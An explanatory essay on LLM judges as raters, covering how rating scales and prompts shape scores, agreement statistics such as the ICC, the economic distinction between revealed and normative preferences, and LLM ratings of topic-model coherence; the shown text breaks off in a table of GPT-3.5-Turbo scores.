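# Language model ratings as judgements: revealed and normative preferences, and sensitivity to scale and framing

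## What is an LLM rating, and what is it used for?

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue or answer text that a user gives it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People mostly use them to write, but they can also grade writing. The user supplies an essay, a summary, a forum comment or another model's answer and asks for a score. The number the model returns is an LLM rating, and a model used this way is called an LLM judge.

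LLM ratings are popular mainly because they are cheaper and faster to collect than human ratings. Human raters must be recruited, instructed and paid, whereas an LLM judge can score thousands of texts in an afternoon and take on a new task as soon as someone writes a new prompt (the text that the model receives). *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) already treats the method as a default for evaluating tasks ranging from machine translation to dialogue. Developers use the scores to compare models and to train them, with high ratings serving as rewards. Social scientists use the scores as measurements. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) mentions political leaning, sentiment and toxicity among the qualities that researchers now have models score.

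### What goes into the prompt

A judge's prompt normally contains a task, some criteria, a scale and the text. Li and colleagues' template for sentence similarity first tells the model that it is an expert in the field. It then gives the task, which is to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and the scale, with blanks for the lowest and highest score. The criteria are overlap in content, sentence structure, vocabulary and overall concept, and the two sentences come after them. In one pair, the first sentence reports Governor Gray Davis's estimate that fires could cost nearly $2 billion, and the second attributes the same figure to state officials. The prompt ends with an instruction to give a single number and no explanation. To change the scale from 0–5 to 0–100, the researchers change the numbers in the blanks and keep the criteria and sentences the same.

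Some rating prompts attach words to the numbers. On one scale in Jo and colleagues' experiment, for example, 1 means "far left", 3 "neutral" and 5 "far right". According to *JudgeStealer* (2026), a prompt may also include a reference answer, and the model may return an explanation with its score. The same paper distinguishes prompted judges from reward models, which developers train specifically to output a score. A reward model's criteria come from its training data, so a user cannot change them in the prompt.

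An LLM generates a rating the same way it generates any other text. At each step, the model computes probabilities for what might come next, and the software usually picks one of the options at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely options. If the probabilities fall mostly on 3 and 4, the same prompt can produce a 3 on one run and a 4 on another.

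### One text at a time, or two

Scoring a single text is pointwise judging. In pairwise judging the model sees two texts and picks the better one. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) contains a prompt of each kind for the same job. The pointwise prompt requests an integer from 0 to 100 for the quality of a response, with helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness as criteria. The pairwise prompt presents two responses to the same question, and the permitted answers are A, B or a tie. (There is also listwise judging, where the model puts a whole set in order.)

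Pairwise judging doesn't use a numerical scale. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) defines it as a function that takes an instruction and two responses and returns one of the two, so nobody has to choose a scale's end points or number of steps. However, a comparison gives only an order, so if both responses are terrible, one still wins or they tie. The number of pairs also grows quickly, reaching 4,950 for 100 texts.

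The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging depends on what the result is for. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes pairwise judging as attractive mainly for automatic model evaluation and learning from AI feedback. Pointwise scores are hard to avoid when someone needs an absolute measure of quality, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) gives reward modelling, grading against a rubric and feedback to students as examples. A student needs to know how good their proof is, not only that it was better than someone else's.

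A pointwise score needs a rating scale, and researchers do not agree on one. Jo and colleagues cite studies that measure toxicity on a continuous scale from 0 to 1 and others that use whole numbers from 1 to 5. Work on improving judges has focused on prompts, criteria and training. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) observes that experiments have rarely varied the numerical scale itself.

### Topic models and their word lists

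One use of LLM ratings needs some background. A topic model is a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a collection of documents. In the most influential version, latent Dirichlet allocation, each topic is a probability distribution over words and each document is a mixture of topics. Political scientists, literary scholars and biologists use these models to find out what a collection too large to read is about. What the user sees is a list of each topic's most probable words. Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, show this one, from a model with fifty topics that they trained on Wikipedia articles:

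> album, band, music, song, released

A reader recognises the topic as recorded music at once, but the model does not provide that name, and some topics may not have one. Software set to find fifty topics will return fifty, including some that mean nothing to anybody. There is usually no answer key to check them against.

Hoyle and colleagues recount a 2009 experiment by Chang and colleagues on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Topic models with lower perplexity tended to produce topics that human readers judged to be worse. Researchers therefore ask people about topic coherence, the degree to which a topic's top words belong together. Raters either score each list of words, conventionally on a three-point scale, or try to spot a foreign word that the researchers have added (word intrusion).

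An LLM can do both jobs. In *Bridging the Evaluation Gap* (Tan and D'Souza, 2025), the prompt lists a topic's words and includes the instruction "Rate the coherence of the topic on a scale of 1 to 3", where 1 means mostly unrelated words and 3 means a clear, unified theme. Three small LLM judges running on one graphics processor took 15 minutes to score fifty topics for coherence, repetitiveness and diversity, and 35 minutes to score a hundred.

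### Putting scores on a common footing

A 4 out of 5 and a 4 out of 10 are obviously different verdicts. Before comparing scores from different scales, researchers normalise them. If $r$ is the raw score and the scale runs from $a$ to $b$, the normalised score is

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

which puts the bottom of every scale at 0 and the top at 1. A 4 on a 1–5 scale becomes $(4-1)/(5-1) = 0.75$. On a 0–10 scale the same 4 becomes 0.4.

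The formula assumes that the steps of a scale are equal, which may not be true for the rater. It also cannot undo rounding. On a whole-number 1–3 scale, the only possible normalised scores are 0, 0.5 and 1, so a text that scored 0.75 on the 1–5 scale must move by at least 0.25, even if the judge is consistent. Rounding alone can therefore cause some of the difference between scores on any two scales.

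Papers also use the word "normalised" for other calculations. Tan and D'Souza subtract each judge's average score and divide by the range of scores that judge gave, so that they can plot the judges side by side. This helps to compare patterns but removes any difference in the judges' average scores. A judge who gives four texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and a judge who gives them 2, 3, 4, 5 end up with the same normalised scores.

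### Three ways for scores to agree

Whether those two judges agree depends on what we mean by agreement. They put the texts in the same order, so their rank correlation, which depends only on order, is 1.00. Their Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the scores fit a straight line when plotted against each other, is also 1.00. But they never give any text the same score. On a 1–5 scale, their scores for each text differ by one point, a quarter of the scale's width.

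The intraclass correlation (ICC) can register that gap. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, describe it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. Each score, in their account, is the sum of an overall average, the text's own deviation from that average, a bias that belongs to the rater, and noise. The absolute-agreement form of the ICC for a single rater is then

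$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{text}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{text}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}$$

For the two judges the pieces are easy to work out:

- The texts differ from one another with a variance of about 1.67, the sample variance of 1, 2, 3, 4.
- The judges' averages are 2.5 and 3.5, which gives a rater variance of 0.5.
- There is no noise, because the gap is exactly one point every time.

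The result is $1.67 / (1.67 + 0.5)$, or about 0.77. Leaving the rater term out of the denominator gives the "consistency" form of the ICC, which here is 1.00 again. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, count ten forms, so an ICC is hard to interpret unless its form is reported.

Some small invented cases show how far the measures can come apart:

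| Scores from one judge | Scores from the other | Rank correlation | Pearson correlation | Absolute-agreement ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 10 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.51 |
| 2, 2, 3, 3 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The judges are exactly one point apart in both the top and bottom rows, but the ICC falls from 0.77 to 0.40. This is because the texts in the bottom row are closer together in score, so the same gap makes up more of the total variance. A low ICC can therefore mean large disagreements or merely similar texts. For this reason, *Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a protocol for a review of measurement methods, distinguishes reliability, the ability to tell objects apart, from agreement, the degree to which scores are identical. The ICC is a ratio that mixes the two. It helps to also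 report the average absolute difference between normalised scores, which is 0.25 in both rows because the judges differ by one point on a 1–5 scale.

Verbal labels for the ICC need the same care. *Stable tendencies in spontaneous working memory usage during flexible behaviour*, a psychology study, takes its labels from Koo and Li, who call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. By that standard, an ICC of 0.77 is "good" even when it comes from two judges who disagree about the score of every text.

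The level of the ratings matters for some uses but not others. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* illustrates this with ratings of attractiveness. A researcher who wants the highest- and lowest-rated faces can use a rater who scores everyone generously, but one who wants all faces above a fixed score cannot. The same is true of LLM judges. Picking the best of five topic models requires only the order of the ratings, while removing every comment with a toxicity rating above 0.7 depends on their level.

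The same statistics apply to a single judge. Li and colleagues had each model score the same items on three scales, normalised the results, and computed the ICC as though each scale were a separate rater. If the choice of scale made no difference, the ICC would be close to 1.

### Three questions about a judge

"Is this judge reliable?" runs together at least three questions, and a judge can do well on one and badly on another.

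An LLM can rate the same item differently when nothing changes between runs, because its output is sampled at random. *Objectifying the Subjective* (Hingmire, Li and colleagues, 2025) prompted GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, five times for each of fifteen topics. One topic about sentence parsing averaged 2.8 on a 1–3 scale, which with whole-number ratings means four 3s and one 2. Averaging over several runs reduces this kind of variation.

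**Does the judge give the same verdict when the scale or the wording changes?** Averaging repeated ratings does not remove this kind of inconsistency. A judge could give the same text 4 every time on a 1–5 scale and 6 every time on a 0–10 scale, which are 0.75 and 0.6 when both scales are converted to a 0-to-1 range. A test for this has to keep the text and the criteria fixed, because otherwise a change in the score might be a sensible response to a different question.

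Hoyle and colleagues call a measurement valid to the extent that it captures what it is supposed to capture in the real world. A judge's ratings can be stable without being valid. For example, a judge that rewarded only length could give consistent ratings across repeated runs and different scales, but it would be useless as a measure of quality. Li and colleagues list a preference for longer answers among the known biases of LLM judges.

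Researchers usually test a judge's validity by comparing its ratings with human ones, but both must measure the same quality. Jo and colleagues left human labels out of their main analysis, which was about consistency across scales. In their political data, the labels described the leaning of the news outlet, while the models scored individual sentences. Comparing the two would penalize a model for rating a neutral sentence from a partisan outlet as neutral.

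Hingmire and colleagues conclude that an LLM's topic scores are its "revealed" preferences, not its "normative" ones. They argue that the response options constrain the scores, which is a problem of scale dependence, and that the scores miss differences human readers see between topics, which is a problem of validity. Evidence for one of these problems does not establish the other.

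## What would it mean for a rating to be a revealed and not a normative preference?

In economics, a revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what somebody does, and a normative preference is one that represents the person's actual interests. Hingmire and colleagues apply these terms to LLM judges, arguing roughly that a model may detect a difference between two topics but still give them the same score, because the prompt permits only a few scores. The researcher therefore learns which scores the model chose, which may not show every difference it could detect.

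One example is a pair of topics from papers on computational linguistics, one about logic and one about neural networks. Human readers found the neural network topic easier to interpret, while GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both topics the same average score on a three-point scale.

If a judge gives fifteen topics whole-number scores from 1 to 3, at least five topics must share a score. Averaging several runs produces values in between, but only when the answers vary from run to run. Two topics can therefore get equal scores even if the model distinguishes between them. But equal scores don't show that it does, because a judge that could not tell the topics apart would also score them equally.

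Judges of chatbot answers provide better evidence on this. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had twelve models score pairs of responses one at a time, and checked whether the response that GPT-4 preferred got the higher score. On a 1–5 scale, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and tied the two in another 42.5%. On a 1–10 scale, ties fell to 27.1% and the share scored in GPT-4's order rose to 61.2%, so some of the ties were evidently between responses that the model could tell apart on a finer scale. However, the share scored in the opposite order also rose, from 7.4% to 11.7%, so by GPT-4's standard some of the differences that the finer scale brought out were wrong.

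Girrbach and colleagues also examined the probabilities the model assigns to each number. Suppose one text gets a 3 with probability 0.9 and a 4 with probability 0.1, while another gets the same scores with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the weighted averages are 3.1 and 3.4. Across their benchmarks, such averages matched or beat ordinary 1–10 scores at picking the better response, by up to five percentage points. This supports the claim that a judge's score can leave out something the model has computed. The weighted average still depends on the scale, however, because the model computes those probabilities for a prompt that names the options.

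### The economics behind the claim

Economists have usually assumed that people's choices show their interests. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) think this assumption is sometimes reasonable. A ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla probably prefers chocolate. But a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock may simply misunderstand the risk. In surveys, workers on average rate their employer's stock as safer than a diversified fund.

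Their best-known example is enrolment in company pension plans. Four American companies switched from requiring new employees to sign up to enrolling them automatically unless they opted out. Under the old rule, 25% to 43% had enrolled six months after joining the company. Under the new rule, enrolment was 86% to 96%. Employees were free to join the plan or stay out under both rules, so if enrolment simply revealed what was good for them, their interests would have to depend on the company's default.

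Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices and interests may have come apart. They had savers in mind, and the signs fit a judge unevenly:

| Warning sign | Example from saving | Does it carry over to an LLM judge? |
|---|---|---|
| Passive choice | Employees stay with the default | Weakly: a judge always has to produce a score |
| Complexity | Participation falls as a plan offers more funds | Yes: "overall quality" packs several criteria into one number |
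| Limited personal experience | Nobody gets much practice at retiring | Yes: a prompted judge gets no feedback on its earlier scores |
| Third-party marketing | Savers pay high fees for funds that are nearly identical to cheap ones | Partly: a writer can tailor a text to impress the judge |
| Intertemporal choice | People plan to save later, and then don't | No |

The last row fails because a judge that scores a word list makes no effort now and gains no benefit later, so it doesn't face the conflict that makes intertemporal choice a problem. Suppose an investment takes 4 units of effort and brings a benefit of 6 one period later, and a person gives anything that isn't immediate half its weight. When she plans ahead, both the effort and the benefit are halved, so the investment is worth −2 + 3 = 1 and she decides to make it. When the day comes, the effort counts in full and the sum is −4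 + 3 = −1, so she backs out, which reveals the opposite preference.

It is less clear whether passive choice applies to ratings. In Girrbach and colleagues' experiment, some judges gave an average of 7 to 8 out of 10 even to the responses that should have lost. A habitual high score looks a bit like a default, but employees keep a default because they procrastinate or take it as advice, and a language model can't procrastinate.

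The claim about topic scores depends on a shortage of options, which is not one of the five signs. On this point, Hingmire and colleagues draw on research into framing, including Goldin and Reck's work on choices that change with presentation.

### From behaviour back to interests

Beshears and colleagues still treat behaviour as evidence, and they describe six ways to infer normative preferences from it. All six are imperfect, but three suit a judge fairly well.

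One way to infer normative preferences from revealed ones is structural estimation. The researcher writes down a model of how people behave, including their biases, fits it to data, and then states which parts of the model count as real interests. For a language model judge, this would mean modelling how a scale turns an evaluation into a number. A second way is to aggregate many choices, which works if the errors cancel out. Averaging a judge's scores helps in the same way, but it doesn't remove a tendency to score everything high. A third is to give more weight to the preferences of experts and people with relevant training. The closest equivalent for a judge is a prompt that includes a reference answer or background documents on the topic.

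Two other approaches were designed for human weaknesses. Under an active decision rule, the employer sets no default and makes everyone choose, as a judge normally must already. The asymptotic approach gives more weight to the choices of experienced people than to those of beginners. New credit card holders, for instance, pay about four times as much in fees as experienced ones. A judge that scores each text in a separate prompt does not gain experience this way, because its earlier scores do not affect its later ones.

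The sixth way is to ask people what they want. This one makes trouble for the whole comparison.

### Is a score a revealed preference at all?

At one company, two-thirds of the employees who answered a survey said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Economists have traditionally ignored such statements because people can say things without consequence. Beshears and colleagues wouldn't take them at face value either, but they argue that self-reports often provide some information about a person's goals and should be given some weight. In their framework, the employees' statements are evidence about their normative preferences, while their actual saving shows their revealed preferences.

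A coherence rating looks much more like the survey answer than the enrolment form, because the researcher asks the model how well some words belong together and the model answers. If anything, that makes the rating a stated preference, and so weak evidence for the normative one. Producing a number is also observable behaviour, but if that made the rating a revealed preference, every answer a model gives would count as one, and the term would no longer distinguish revealed preferences from stated ones.

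Most research on LLM preferences defines "stated" and "revealed" in a way that makes ratings stated, though papers draw the line in different places. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) contrasts the principles a model articulates in response to general prompts with its decisions in concrete scenarios. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compares abstract rankings of values with choices in detailed dilemmas. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a choice as revealed only if the model then has to carry out the task it picked, so a decision about an imaginary trolley is still stated. A coherence score concerns a concrete word list, which might make it revealed by the looser standard, but it has no consequences for the judge and so doesn't meet the stricter one.

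Attaching consequences to the judge's choice would not obviously help. If a judge had to write an essay about whichever topic it picked, its choice might reveal which topic it would rather write about, and that could easily be the less coherent one. The judge is supposed to assess coherence whether or not it "likes" the topic. Calling the score a preference uses a word about wanting to describe a judgement, which is harmless as long as nobody relies on the parts of the economics that depend on wanting.

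### Whose "actual interests"?

The phrase "actual interests" assumes that the agent has interests. An employee who saves too little will be poorer in old age, so her enrolment decision can be wrong. An LLM judge that gives a topic 2 instead of 3 is no worse off. To make sense of a judge's normative preference, we have to replace interests with something else, and there are two candidates.

One possibility is that a rating reveals the model's own stable evaluation, the verdict it would reach regardless of the scale, the wording or random sampling. Hingmire and colleagues seem to mean this when they suggest that a model may detect variation that its scores do not show. On this reading, a score is wrong if it does not match the model's evaluation, even if that evaluation is foolish.

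The other possible standard for a rating is the evaluation that the user wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) defends a similar view about AI systems in general, arguing that they should follow normative standards that fit their social role instead of preferences. A judge's role is to evaluate on someone's behalf. On this reading, a score is wrong if it differs from the one a good evaluator would give in that role, even if it perfectly reports the model's own evaluation.

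A rating can easily be a revealed preference without being a normative one. A topic model trained on poems produced the list "night light moon stars day dark sun sleep sky wind". A judge might rate it as highly coherent on every scale because the words are obviously related to the night sky. Hingmire and colleagues point out that labelling this topic "Celestial Phenomena" would be a mistake, since poets often use such words figuratively. A literary scholar who wants to know whether the topic picks out a theme in the poems may learn little from the judge's 3 out of 3, even if that rating is stable and sincere.

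Their evidence also fits the user's evaluation better than the model's own, because a gap between the scores and human readers' views doesn't show what the model had detected.

The user's evaluation is itself an imperfect standard. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, treat a judge as valid to the extent that it can stand in for human raters, and stress that several ratings of the same text can be correct when the criteria are ambiguous or people disagree on principle. Users may also be unable to say what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), an AI agent that learned from people's past choices served them better on the whole than one that followed their written instructions, largely because people struggled to put their preferences into words. A judge's prompt is also a written instruction, so the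 judge may follow it faithfully and still miss what the user wanted.

### Working back from the score

If there is an evaluation behind the score, recovering it is an instance of the problem that *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes. Its example is a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks accordingly. The owner can't resist Doritos and so used to buy only small bags. The pantry detects that the bags always get eaten and orders bigger ones. It predicts the owner's behaviour very well, but the owner wanted to eat fewer Doritos.

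More data would not fix the pantry, because it would only improve the pantry's predictions of what people eat. Kleinberg et al. compare the task to sonar. A submarine commander measures only how long an echo takes to return. Converting that time into a distance requires knowing the speed of sound in the water, which depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. Similarly, inferring a mental state from behaviour requires a model of how the mental state produces the behaviour. Ten thousand more scores on a 1–5 scale would help predict the next score, but they aren't enough on their own to work out how much of a score is due to the scale.

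Guerdan and colleagues offer a model of this kind for human raters. Each rater has a stable set of options that they would consistently endorse if they rated carefully. Lapses of attention may change that set, and then the form forces the rater to pick one option from it. In symbols,

$$O = F(E\,\theta^*)$$

where $\theta^*$ is the share of raters with each stable set, $E$ contains the probabilities of error, $F$ contains the probabilities of picking each option from a set, and $O$ is the share of raters who end up choosing each option.

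Even when raters make no errors, it is hard to infer from their ratings which answers they find reasonable. Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic, yes or no, and 60% find only "yes" reasonable while 40% find both answers reasonable. If that 40% split evenly, 80% of the answers will be "yes". But the result would also be 80% if 80% of raters found only "yes" reasonable and the other 20% found only "no" reasonable. The ratings would be the same for a comment that many people find borderline and for one that divides them sharply. Letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable would distinguish the two cases.

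Kleinberg et al. also recommend, as a general remedy, collecting several kinds of behaviour that mislead in different ways. Social media companies could compare quick clicks with slower acts such as reading an article to the end. Someone studying a judge could compare its scores on several scales, its pairwise choices and its token probabilities. The inversion can be useful without being perfect. Kleinberg et al. say that they cannot hope to measure "true preferences", and that they are not sure what the phrase means.

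### Perhaps there is nothing to recover

Many psychologists share that doubt. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments in which equivalent ways of asking for a preference produce systematically different answers, and concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. Slovic compares this view to that of a baseball umpire in an old joke, who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them.

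The classic experiment took place partly on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. Players saw two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each:

- The safer bet gave an 11 in 12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance to lose 24.
- The long shot gave a 2 in 12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance to lose 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But when they had to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet asked more for the long shot. Economists suspected a flaw in the experiment and tried larger stakes, better instructions and other controls, but the reversals mostly persisted, disappearing only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

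One explanation is that the form of the answer draws attention to matching features of the question. A price is in dollars, so dollar prizes weigh more heavily when people set a price. In support of this, reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and dinners instead of money.

The comparison with judges is quite direct, because Slovic counts rating scales among the methods that can give a different order of preference from choice. We can find the heavier of two objects by comparing them on a balance or by weighing each one separately, and the order will be the same. Pairwise judging is like using the balance and pointwise judging is like weighing separately, but with preferences the two methods often give different orders. The summary of a later book on such findings, edited by Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006), suggests that people sometimes build preferences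 from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones, and the end points of a rating scale are one cue available to a judge.

An LLM presumably constructs its score, in that it computes one from the whole prompt, including the scale. A constructed score can still be stable, just as someone who works out 17 × 24 from scratch every time will still get 408. The score is stable if the computation gives the same verdict when only the scale changes.

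### What should happen when the scale changes

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) adds another possibility, that some of the human ratings developers use to train LLMs are "non-attitudes", answers people give without having an opinion. On this account, genuine preferences should stay the same over time and across equivalent wordings, and constructed preferences should be less stable than genuine ones but more stable than non-attitudes.

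Suppose a judge gives three texts 2, 3 and 4 on a 1–5 scale, and then scores them again from 0 to 20. The numbers below are invented:

| What lies behind the scores | Scores from 0 to 20 | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|
| A stable evaluation, faithfully reported | 5, 10, 15 | The same normalised scores, apart from rounding |
| A stable evaluation, distorted by the scale | 8, 12, 16 | Different levels but the same order |
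| An evaluation constructed for each prompt | 8, 16, 12 | Possibly a different order as well |
| No evaluation | 13, 4, 9 | No lasting order, even when the same scale is used again |

If the scale distorts a stable evaluation, a researcher may be able to correct for it. In the second row, every normalised score on the new scale is 0.2 plus 0.8 times the old one, so a user who knew this could convert one set into the other. The revealed–normative distinction was made for this case, in which a stable evaluation lies behind the behaviour and the bias can be modelled. In the third row, the second and third texts have swapped order. No conversion that treats all texts alike can restore the original order, and neither scale is obviously the right one.

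Real scores will be harder to sort. A judge that constructs its evaluations could still shift every text's score by the same amount, so a uniform shift fits both views. Two texts of similar quality may also swap places by chance, so a reversal is weak evidence unless it persists over repeated runs. Repeatability, a useful test for people, is too easy for a language model to pass, because at temperature zero even an arbitrary score will come out nearly the same each time.

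If "normative" refers to the evaluation the user wants, changing the scale can't show whether a rating is a normative preference. If the scores change between scales, they can't all match what the user wants, but even consistent scores may not match it.

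## Can a language model rate the coherence of topics?

How well a language model rates coherence depends a good deal on the topics. ChatGPT's ratings of 300 topics of mixed quality agreed with people's ratings nearly as well as people agreed with each other. But when GPT-3.5-Turbo rated fifteen topics that were probably all fairly coherent, its scores barely differed from topic to topic and did not agree with readers' judgements. The claim that LLM ratings are revealed preferences comes from this second experiment.

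### How people judge topics

For word intrusion, Hoyle and colleagues showed crowdworkers six words at a time, five from the topic's top ten and an intruder that was improbable in that topic but probable in another. One item was "painting, paintings, casualties, painter, literary, poems". "Casualties" stands out because the other five words concern the arts. When the words are all unrelated, none stands out, so raters have to guess and have a one in six chance of being right.

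Word intrusion and three-point ratings both take many people, so developers of topic models came to rely on formulas instead. The most common is normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{NPMI}(x, y) = \frac{\log \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\log p(x,y)}$$

Suppose two words each appear in 1% of the ten-word stretches in a large text collection. By chance, they would appear together in 0.01% of the stretches, which gives an NPMI of 0. If they appear together in 0.5%, the NPMI is about 0.74. A topic's score is the average NPMI over all pairs of its top words.

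Hoyle and colleagues surveyed forty papers on neural topic models. All of them claimed better coherence than earlier models, but none included a systematic human evaluation. They then collected human ratings and intrusion answers for topics from LDA and two neural models. One of the neural models clearly had the best NPMI scores. In the human evaluation, that model did better than LDA on word intrusion but worse on ratings, and the average ratings were all between 2.5 and 2.8 out of 3. Even with the best formula, about a fifth of the significant differences did not appear in the human scores.

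One reason is that the formulas give high scores to obscure words that always appear together. A topic from the *New York Times* began "inc 6mo earns otc rev qtr", abbreviations from company earnings reports. Its NPMI was 0.56, but people rated it only 1.60 out of 3. A topic about city government had an NPMI of 0.09 and a human rating of 2.53.

Coherence formulas still disagree with human judgements. In *When Numbers Tell Half the Story*, Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues (2026) tested six topic models on philosophy of science articles, with philosophy students as raters. Top2Vec had the best coherence by formula but the worst result on word intrusion, where students found 69% of the intruders. BERTopic ranked second to last by formula but first on intrusion, with 90%.

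### Asking a chatbot instead

Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, had ChatGPT do both human tasks on Hoyle and colleagues' 300 topics. They adapted the instructions that the crowdworkers had received, and computed rank correlations with the average human scores:

| Task | ChatGPT and people | Best formula and people | People and other people |
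|---|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 3 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Word intrusion | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT clearly beat the formulas on ratings. On word intrusion, it found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they succeeded on different topics, so ChatGPT's success on a topic did not reliably predict whether people would find that topic coherent.

The good result on ratings needed a capable model. FLAN-T5 XL, a smaller open model, reached a correlation of only 0.25, and two other open models mostly failed. Removing the description of the text collection from the prompt mattered much less, lowering ChatGPT's correlation only from 0.59 to 0.57. However, a rank correlation doesn't measure the level of the scores, and all the raters used a 1–3 scale, so we don't know what would happen on another scale.

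Other researchers adopted LLM ratings without checking them against people. In *Contextualized Topic Coherence Metrics*, Rahimi, Naacke and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to score topics on a "3-point scale" that had four whole numbers, from 0 (worst) to 3 (best). They compared the results with the formulas and inspected examples. Some scores look right, such as 3 for "tesla, rt, model, car, supercharger" and 1 for "achieving, transition, late, transport, precision". But on a collection of newsgroup posts, ChatGPT gave its highest average score to Top2Vec, which Rahimi and colleagues criticise for producing "trash topics", including one made of fragments of an email signature. Most of the formulas they wanted to improve on had also ranked Top2Vec first.

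Tan and D'Souza also used no human ratings, but they asked each of their three judges about the same topics in more than one way, and the answers were not always consistent. All three judges gave BERTopic the highest average coherence rating. But when the prompt asked for words that did not belong, Llama listed more for BERTopic than for any other topic model in the fifty-topic runs.

Mistral's ratings of repetitiveness are stranger still. On the newsgroup posts, its average on a 1–3 scale was 2.000 for all four topic models. Yet when it had to list the words that duplicated another word's meaning, it listed anywhere from 2.0 to 2.6 per topic, depending on the topic model. So the lists varied while the ratings stood still. (The lists weren't very accurate. When the researchers planted a duplicate, Mistral found it in only 37% of cases.)

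More recent papers still use the 1–3 scale, including *Similar but Not Redundant* (2026), which also uses word intrusion. In *S2WTM* (2025), GPT-4 gave the best topic model a mean of 2.7 and a median of 3.0, so at least half of its topics received the top rating. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) reports averages of 2.5 to 2.9 for its own models on standard datasets. Averages this close to the maximum leave little room for a better topic model to score higher.

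### Thirty-six readers, fifteen topics

Hingmire and colleagues raised the more basic objection that a list of related words may not help anyone understand a collection. They define a topic as coherent if something, such as a theme, place or action, continues across its words. They call it interpretable for a person who can build a scenario in which those words would occur together.

To study this, they fitted fifty LDA topics to each of three collections: research papers on computational linguistics, US Senate speeches from 2015–2017, and questions about software design from Stack Overflow. They chose five topics from each collection. Twelve people with experience of language processing read the topics from the research papers, fourteen people read those from the Senate speeches, and ten people with software experience read those from Stack Overflow.

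Each person saw the 25 most probable words of five topics. They gave each topic a label, explained their reasoning, and rated their agreement with ten statements from 0 to 100:

- **Knowledge:** even a novice could understand the words; I would need to see the documents.
- **Coherence:** the words have a connected meaning; the topic could be split into subtopics.
- **Interpretability:** I can infer the context; I could quickly find a helpful Wikipedia article; the topic is easy to label.
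- **Reflexivity:** my label wouldn't change later; others would read the topic similarly; the order of the words doesn't matter.

Readers agreed far more about some topics than others. The ICC was 0.96 for a Senate topic about student loans and 0.45 for one about freedom. Both figures are for the average of fourteen readers' ratings. For a single reader, whose ratings are less reliable, the equivalent values are about 0.63 and 0.06.

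The labels help to explain the low figure. The freedom topic included "freedom", "religious", "american", "government", "cuba", "liberty" and "war". One reader labelled it "Religious Freedom in American Government", another "Spanish-American War", and a third "Random". Hingmire and colleagues think that readers anchor on a few words that strike them and interpret the rest to fit. The first reader started from "religious" and "freedom" and decided that Cuba didn't belong, while the second started from Cuba and found the religious words confusing.

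### The same topics on three points and on five

Hingmire and colleagues then gave the fifteen topics to GPT-3.5-Turbo, using Stammbach and colleagues' prompt, which asks how related the words are to each other. They ran it on two scales, with and without a description of the task and the text collection, and averaged five answers each time. The scales had these labels:

| Normalised score | 1–3 scale | 1–5 scale |
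|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, not very related | 1, not very related |
| 0.25 | | 2, somewhat related |
| 0.50 | 2, moderately related | 3, moderately related |
| 0.75 | | 4, related |
| 1 | 3, very related | 5, very related |

Here are some of the scores from the prompt without a description:

| Topic | Score from 1 to 3 | Normalised | Score from 1 to 5 | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zika and women's health | 2.0 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
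| BERT (a language model) | 2.0 | 0.50 | 3.8 | 0.70 |
| Student loans | 2.2 | 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Logic | 2.4 | 0.70 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Sentence parsing | 2.8 | 0.90 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
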